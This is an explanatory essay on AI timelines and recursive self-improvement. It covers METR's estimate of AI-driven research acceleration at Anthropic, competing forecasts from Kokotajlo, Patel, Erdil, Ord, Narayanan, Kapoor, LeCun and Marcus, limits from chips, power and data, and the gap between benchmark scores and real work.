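Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summed up what many people in AI safety expect from it. Within a few years AI will do most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. The argument for the first two steps runs roughly like this:

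1. AI already speeds up AI research, and its contribution is growing fast.
2. Much of AI research consists of problems with checkable results, which AI solves best.
3. Once AI does all the research, each improvement will help it to find the next one sooner.
4. Better learning methods improve AI at nearly everything, not only at research.

If all four premises are true, AI will overtake the best human experts in every field soon after it automates AI research.

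The main evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After three months of work inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

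The AI Futures Project's November 10 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), interprets METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Four-fifths of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a team that works faster spends more of its time waiting for results.

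The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods to estimate when it would arrive. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

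| Method | Forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
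| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the Project's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods use evidence about a single company. The Project's model also did badly at predicting the speedup that prompted the update. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

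### How the Project's forecasts moved

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. In 2021 he had forecast the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called that forecast a garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped write the Project's best-known work, *AI 2027*. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo already considered that timeline early, though many readers took the scenario for a firm prediction.

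In late 2025, the Project moved its forecasts to later dates. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This is an easier milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

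The forecast dates moved closer again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly and added a new method. The old method relied on METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The new method assumes that the gain in programmers' speed keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and further doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

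In August Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher sooner than the others did, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. Three months later the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The Project estimated that AI's contribution to research was by then five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. To their credit, the forecasters have readily changed their minds when new evidence came in, but dates that move this much in a year could easily move again.

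### Patel's change of mind

Patel had argued for more than a year that AI was less useful because it learned poorly on the job. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could do so as early as 2027.

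Patel cited METR's report and the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. But progress in mathematics influenced Patel most, as AI had gone from adding numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Problem in 2026.

Ord had objected that AI proves theorems without showing that it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepted this but argued that the limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians are disappointed by a proof that teaches them nothing, because they want to understand things, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why. A system that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department. Patel cited as an example a researcher's view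 that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

Some readers replied that researchers must first decide what to measure, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into good measures. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's error on text it has not seen or the time it needs to master an unfamiliar video game. Patel conceded that present systems are worse than humans at almost everything, but expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. This forecast depends on narrow skill at AI research leading to general improvement, as when the transformer, invented for translation, also worked for images.

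### Whether the feedback loop speeds up

Everything in this forecast after the automation of research depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it can do. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first, so suppose also that each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Then

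time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *k*/2

If *k* is 1.5 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 9 months, about 7 months and about 5 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so progress would explode until it hit some other limit. If *k* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. In practice, a fixed supply of chips also limits experiments, so doubling AI's ability would less than double the amount of research, and an explosion would require *k* to be well below 2.

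Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) puts more weight on the present speed-up, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

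### Progress continues, but full automation takes longer

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks an explosion of this kind is unlikely to come soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on November 27, he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude without more chips or new human data. It might, for example, make ten years of progress in six months.

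Erdil argues that fast progress so far has come with fast-growing supplies of chips and data, and that there is too little evidence to be highly confident that better software could keep the loop going without that growth. Erdil put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years. In Patel's summary, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

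Even Erdil, a relatively cautious forecaster, expects progress to continue in the meantime. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

In an earlier podcast, Erdil gave other reasons for expecting a long wait, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He said AI had improved slowly at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical tasks. In this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, skills that people find effortless, such as walking through a cluttered room, can be harder for machines than mathematics, perhaps because those skills evolved over such a long time.

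Erdil's dates have come much closer, too, though they are for different milestones. *AI Timelines*, a discussion from 2023, gives three forecasters' medians for when AI could do 99% of the jobs then done remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Ajeya Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Erdil later forecast 2045 for all remote work, and now forecasts 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then earlier again, and is now close to where it was in 2023.

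Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be confident of either an early or a late date. Well-informed people from different fields disagree widely, and none of them has much reason to assume that the others are wrong. Most of them are also very unsure of their own dates. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

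Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that had doubled the pace of science and technology. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave several reasons why it might be more than a decade away:

- Models keep saturating benchmarks, but nobody knows how many further abilities stand between the latest benchmark and general intelligence.
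- Companies cannot keep raising their spending and buying up existing chip capacity at the same rate.
- Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with quick, clear results. An AI that learned in this way to run a café at a profit might first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss.
- AI research may depend on rare new ideas, which present systems have not shown they can produce, rather than on a long series of small improvements.

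Ord's forecast is broad, but he still sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and he thinks governments do too little to prepare for that. He made the forecast before METR's November report, which gives people who share his approach a reason to put more weight on early dates.

### Capable AI changes the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out their view in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In June 2026 the newsletter of Kapoor and Narayanan still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Their argument concerns speed:

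1. A technology changes the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, and people and institutions then adapt to those products.
2. The last stage depends on training, habits, laws and safety checks, which a better model does little to speed up.
3. Earlier general technologies took decades to get through these stages.

They conclude that AI's largest economic and social effects will also take decades, even if its abilities grow quickly.

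A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is a product, and legal work changes only when law firms widely adopt the tool. Electricity followed the same course. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work.

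Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores are a good guide to this process. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products and points out that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using reasoning models on a given day, according to figures that O'Reilly, a technology publisher, attributed to OpenAI's chief executive. Those figures date from the summer of 2025 and are weak evidence of use today.

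Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption would be slow even with recursive self-improvement. This is where he disagrees most with Kokotajlo, whom he debated in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). If Williams's account of the superintelligence view is right, adopting AI far beyond human ability would not have to take decades, as it did with electricity, because the AI could design the products, reorganize the companies and do much of the adapting itself.

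Some of what Ord said in his interview supports Narayanan and Kapoor. He compared a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. Running a large company may require having lived through a recession or a scandal, and an AI cannot learn from events that have not happened yet, however many copies of it there are. Ord thought such a system might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become able to do senior jobs.

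The slow-adoption argument does not require AI to remain weak. A critical forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresaw AI that could advise chief executives on most or all of their big decisions, and argues that such a system would be AGI or very close to it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. She suggested asking them how many years of progress in fields such as batteries and robotics would happen in one calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' thinking. Someone who answers "two" expects a very different future from someone who answers "a hundred", even if they agree about when AGI will arrive.

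### Present methods are missing something

LeCun and Marcus doubt that more training of the current kind would lead to general intelligence at all, though each thinks something different is missing.

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He also holds that an intelligent agent has to predict the results of its actions, which a language model trained to predict the next word does not learn to do reliably. He therefore thinks no amount of text will be enough to produce such an agent, a view he repeated at Davos in January 2026.

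He has often made the point with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as a large language model gets from almost all the public text on the internet, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison shows how much information vision carries, but not how much of it a child needs. People born blind also develop general intelligence.

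LeCun wants to build a "world model" instead, a system that predicts what would happen next given the present situation and a possible action. It plans by predicting the results of many sequences of actions and picking one that meets its goal. LeCun's designs predict a simplified description of what would happen rather than every detail. For example, a robot about to knock a glass off a table needs to predict that the glass will break, but not where each piece will land. LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, and his new company works on this approach.

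Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples but fail unpredictably on others. They do not reliably apply a general rule the way an ordinary program does, and making them larger has not fixed this. He concludes that general intelligence requires combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

Unreliability matters most in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. This assumes the agent never notices and corrects a mistake. LeCun has also used a similar calculation to argue against language models.

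In 2026 Marcus argued that the hand-written rules in Claude Code supported his view, and stressed that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had relied on Lean. Crediting these tools makes his position harder to test. If companies can supply what he says is missing by connecting a language model to existing software, then "present methods" already include some of what he asks for, and he could be right about neural networks but wrong about how far the industry's systems will go. He has made a clearer forecast by ruling out AGI in 2026 and 2027.

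### How the views compare

Kokotajlo agrees with LeCun and Marcus that current systems have real limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, but he expects these to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Even if something is missing, AI might find it, though that depends largely on whether systems that still lack it can do the research needed to discover it. They may be able to if AI research mostly involves trying many small changes and keeping what works. If it depends on rare new ideas, as Ord suspects it might, people may still have to supply them.

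People who hold the four views below could accept METR's chart, Epoch AI's index and every published score, and still disagree about where the trends lead.

| Holders | Will the trends continue? | Will gains on tests carry over to work and the economy? | Will gains of the present kind lead to general intelligence? | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Patel | Yes, and they will speed up | Yes, soon after AI automates its own research | Yes, because automated research will remove the remaining limits | AI beats top experts at nearly everything: 35–65% chance before 2028 (the Project). AI matches them in every field: by 2030 (Patel) |
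| Erdil, Ord | Probably, but growth in chips and data may limit the pace | Gradually, and later for work that is hard to check | Uncertain, and new ideas may be necessary | Full automation: median 2040 (Erdil). Transformative AI: median 2038 (Ord) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They can accept this | Only slowly, as people and institutions adapt | Their argument does not depend on it | Largest effects take decades; no date for AGI |
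| LeCun, Marcus | They can accept this for tasks with checkable answers | Not where work requires reliability or an understanding of the physical world | No | Never from text alone (LeCun). No AGI in 2026 or 2027 (Marcus) |

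## Will the trends continue?

Forecasting whether the trends will continue requires evidence about what drives them, including chips, money and new methods, and about how long each can keep growing. Nobody can tell from past progress alone, because a trend that will soon slow looks much like one that will continue.

### How little warning a curve gives

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. At any point on the curve,

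growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − level / ceiling)

At 10% of the quantity's ceiling, its growth rate is therefore only 10% below its initial value. Suppose METR's time horizon follows such a curve and at first doubled every 3.6 months, its recent pace.

| Share of the ceiling | Growth rate, compared with the start | Pace at that moment, as a doubling time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months | 12 months earlier |
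| 10% | 90% | 4 months | Now |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months | 11 months later |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months | 23 months later |

Even halfway up an S-curve, the time horizon would still be half of what the original exponential trend would give. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so one measurement could not reveal a gap that small. Several models in a row would have to fall below the trend before anyone could be confident of a slowdown.

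METR fits an exponential because, in data up to March 2025, it matched the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects the logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling. The exponential is a sensible way to describe the past, but it cannot rule out a ceiling. The comparison with the hyperbola also predates most of the recent speed-up, so it is weak evidence against faster-than-exponential growth now.

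### Trusting a trend without knowing its cause

Some technology trends have lasted for decades even though nobody knew in advance how engineers would sustain them. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024, which works out to a doubling every two years. Whenever one manufacturing technique reached its limit, engineers found another. Anyone who predicted the trend would end whenever the next technique was unknown would have been wrong many times.

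Long-running trends in computing can stall or reverse. Processors' clock speed, the number of steps they take each second, rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004 but has not even doubled since, because faster chips produced too much heat. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, so computing power kept growing. In a more recent example, Wiblin noted that the cost of a given amount of compute had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but that the rent for an Nvidia H100 chip then rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

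The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for judging a trend when its age is the only thing known about it:

chance of lasting at least *x* more years = age / (age + *x*)

METR's trend since 2019 is almost eight years old, so the rule gives it about a 72% chance of lasting three more years. The faster trend since 2024 has about a 49% chance. The rule assumes that the present is an ordinary point in the trend's duration. That is doubtful because companies are using up chips and money much faster than suppliers and investors can provide more.

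### Chips and money

Training compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year, while the capacity of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. If both rates continue, the share of new capacity needed for one leading training run will double every year. A share of 1% now would reach 100% in less than seven years, since seven doublings multiply it by 128.

It is realistic to assume that a large training run uses about 1% of a year's new AI chips. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which at 40% utilization is equivalent to about 145,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled that year to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so roughly 13 million were new, and 145,000 is about 1.1% of that. If current trends continued, a single run would need every new chip by about 2032. Developers also need chips for experiments and customers, and if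 a run could use no more than a tenth of the new ones, growth in training compute would have to slow by late 2028. Using older chips as well would delay either date by only about nine months.

So far, the top companies' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

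Spending would then have to rise 2.7-fold a year to keep up fourfold growth, because chips deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US economy. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies could still train better models with the chips they had, and even flat spending would add to their stock of chips for years.

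Revenue can support a few more years of growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put revenue growth at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Wiblin estimated that the industry would need about $600 billion in annual revenue to earn a good return on its 2026 spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for more than $200 billion a year by December.

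Factories may be a tighter limit than money. Chipmakers print AI chips with extremely complex machines, and Wiblin reported that the number in use grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have got around this partly by buying capacity that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and games. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI will use so much of the world's chips and memory that little will be left to divert.

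### Power, time and data

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading systems had doubled every year. The largest data centers now draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, so on that trend they would need 16 gigawatts by 2030. A site of this size takes about two years to build, so outsiders can see some of what is coming. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. At that rate, computing power would double about every 11 months, slower than the recent trend of every seven months, although another company could build a larger site first.

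Developers have also been training their models for longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and it makes little economic sense to continue past a certain point. A company that wants a finished model by a given date can start now or wait for better chips and methods. If those improve at a combined rate of *g* times a year, and the company cannot upgrade during the run, the most useful length is

best length in years = 1 / ln(*g*)

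Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4 and the best length for a training run 8.6 months. It expected the longest runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead assumed a limit of one year and estimated that the longest runs would reach it in March 2029. After that, training compute would grow 3.2-fold a year rather than 4.8-fold unless companies added chips faster.

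The supply of training text is also limited. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the public internet held the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human writing, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this shortage in mathematics and programming. It helps much less with work that is hard to check, so the shortage would probably slow progress there first.

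These estimates make a slowdown in training compute likely around 2028 to 2030. Epoch AI still writes on its dashboard that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Measured capability also doesn't have to slow down when its inputs do. Growth in new chip capacity slowed sharply after 2023, yet test scores then rose faster.

### The cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Toby Ord has argued that companies cannot keep increasing the spending behind recent gains. Part of his argument concerns training. Suppose a model's initial training takes 100 units of compute and its reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that makes the total 5.5 times as large. If each tenfold increase improves the model by about the same amount, the first gains need little extra compute,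 but later ones are limited by how fast the whole compute budget can grow. This is why *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the slower trend of earlier years.

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks the model a question. In January 2026 Wiblin suggested that longer reasoning might account for more than half of the previous year's gains. If that continued, using AI would eventually cost more than paying a person to do the same task.

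Anders Cairns Woodruff replied that AI had not improved by becoming more expensive relative to human workers. According to Wiblin's account of the analysis, which Redwood Research carried out on METR's tasks, models now write hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as they did several years ago, but they also do much longer tasks. The cost of a successful attempt has stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost. If people charge $100 an hour, the AI costs about $3 for a one-hour task and $120 for a 40-hour one. In July, Wiblin largely withdrew the January argument, noting that companies could let a model think 30 times as long on an important problem before it cost as much as a person.

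Woodruff's reply is convincing about price, at least for the software tasks METR uses. It doesn't address the argument about training, because the 3% leaves out the cost of making the model. There may also be too few chips to do all the work customers want, even if each task is cheap. Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which fits the rise in chip rental prices.

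### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the best evidence that AI research might speed up enough to offset slower growth in chips. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled from its March 2024 to October 2025 baseline, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the estimate for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal figures on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

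The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the models from before October 2025 and another to those since, including some that Anthropic had not released. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

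METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It credited AI with most of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers were still doing the most important parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

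Anthropic's redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

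METR did not go looking for this result, which is somewhat reassuring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain as OpenAI, but later. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the industry's leading score did not speed up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier change, since they were not yet good enough to help much. If large-scale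 reinforcement learning caused both changes, the new pace is not evidence that AI is improving itself.

This explanation fits the public data well, since it could account for both the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers and Epoch AI's finding that the industry's best score still rises by 14 points a year. METR saw internal evidence suggesting that AI was the main cause, but outsiders can't assess it.

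A larger model could also explain part of the rise. In July, Wiblin noted that Anthropic's scores had jumped with Mythos, reportedly about five times as large as its predecessor, and then seemed to rise at their earlier pace again. METR's newer data make it unlikely that a jump alone explains the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump fitted the data quite well if the trend afterwards was 1.63 times as steep as before. In that case, Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

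METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times covers most of these possibilities. Anthropic has probably accelerated somewhat, but how much of that comes from AI is far less certain. More data could help decide between the explanations. If AI is causing the speed-up, Anthropic's trend should steepen again as its models improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time.

### When feedback would outrun the limits

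Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so faster progress in one can make up for slower growth in the other. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency grows 10 times, which was Anson Ho's best guess, the combined factor is 50. If compute growth fell to 2.5 times a year, in line with new chips, efficiency would have to grow 20 times a year to keep the combined factor at 50. That means finding improvements about 1.3 times as fast, since 10^1.3 is about 20. If efficiency had been growing only 3 times a year, it would have to grow 6 times a year instead, which means finding improvements about 1.6 times as fast.

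If METR is right and AI is the cause, AI has already done more than this. Cotra calculated that doubling the overall pace without faster growth in compute would take algorithmic progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling output with the same chips would then take nine times as much labor. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 times because researchers have been using up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about 12 times, though Wiblin warns that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

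Matching the old pace for a while is easier than sustaining it. The last section's simple model of the feedback loop assumed that each doubling of AI's ability doubles the research it can do. With a fixed number of chips, the square root above means that research rises only 1.41-fold (√2), so progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of ability took less than 1.41 times as much research as the one before. That limit would be higher if a doubling of ability were worth more than a doubling of labor. If it were worth four times the labor, for example, the limit would be 2.

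Davidson thinks this link between ability and labor is much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in test scores seems to have produced a large gain in useful work. Davidson also thinks the doubling of progress rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labor is almost useless unless the supply of chips speeds up too. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, which would tie progress in algorithms to growth in training compute.

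*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and past productivity gains give some reason for doubt. An AI researcher told Wiblin that work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Yet over that decade, such gains had only kept progress roughly constant.

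If AI can do most AI research by 2028, faster progress in algorithms may more than make up for slower growth in chips. If that happens several years later, companies may first face a period in which spending can't rise as quickly and most gains come from gradual improvements. For this reason, some people in the industry think AGI is more likely to arrive very soon or much later than at a date in between.

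### How predicted slowdowns have fared

People have been predicting a slowdown for years. The table lists some of the best-known cases, along with two forecasts discussed above.

| Date | Reason to expect a slowdown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall", partly because larger models were still unreliable | GPT-4 far outperformed earlier models a year later, though it still made things up |
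| November 2024 | Press reports described disappointing gains from making models larger | Reasoning models had just appeared, and the best scores rose about twice as fast |
| August 2025 | Many people saw GPT-5 as a flop | It was on the existing trend, and coding agents improved sharply within months |
| January 2026 | Wiblin argued that longer reasoning would make AI too expensive | Wiblin largely withdrew the argument in July |
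| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons* expected gains from reinforcement learning to slow in 2026 or 2027 | METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November |

Several of these predictions were partly right. Making models larger brought disappointing gains on its own in late 2024, and Marcus's complaint about reliability held up for years. The forecasters mostly went wrong by assuming that companies would have nothing else to try when one method became less effective. Someone in 2004 might have made a similar mistake by concluding that computers would stop getting faster because clock speeds had stopped rising.

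This record is a good reason to distrust the next claim that AI has hit a wall because one model disappointed people, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the limits on chips and money. Those limits follow from growth rates that cannot all continue, and most of the limits would not be expected to have slowed progress yet. The deadline for the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* is also still a year away.

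## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

As test scores have risen, AI has also gotten better at the work employers need done, especially in software. But AI agents still do much worse at real work than their test scores suggest, even inside the companies that build them.

### How jobs differ from tests

A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions and every file needed to do it, and a program marks the result. At work, someone asked to find out why sales fell must first decide what would count as an answer, and may need to know things that nobody wrote down, such as which department's figures are unreliable. A mistake at work can also do more damage than losing one point on a test, because a wrong payment or a deleted database can cost more than all the successful work was worth.

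Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that even designers who want realistic benchmarks tend to settle for tasks with a clear end and an easily scored result, because they need to run the tests quickly and often. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people. A model that makes a large gain on such a test has beaten its predecessors but may still be far below a professional's standard.

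Automatic scoring can also pass work that an employer would reject. In an experiment METR published in March 2026, four maintainers, who decide which changes public software projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the result probably understates what they could have done on the job.

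### How small errors add up

The table shows an agent's chance of finishing tasks of different lengths, assuming that every step carries the same risk of a fatal mistake and that the agent never corrects one.

| Fatal mistakes per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

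An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which puts it in the third row of the table rather than the second. Over 500 steps, its chance of finishing rises from under 1% to 61%. This is one reason agents do so well in programming, where they can run the tests, see what failed and try again. An agent negotiating with a supplier may not learn of its mistake until the deal has fallen through.

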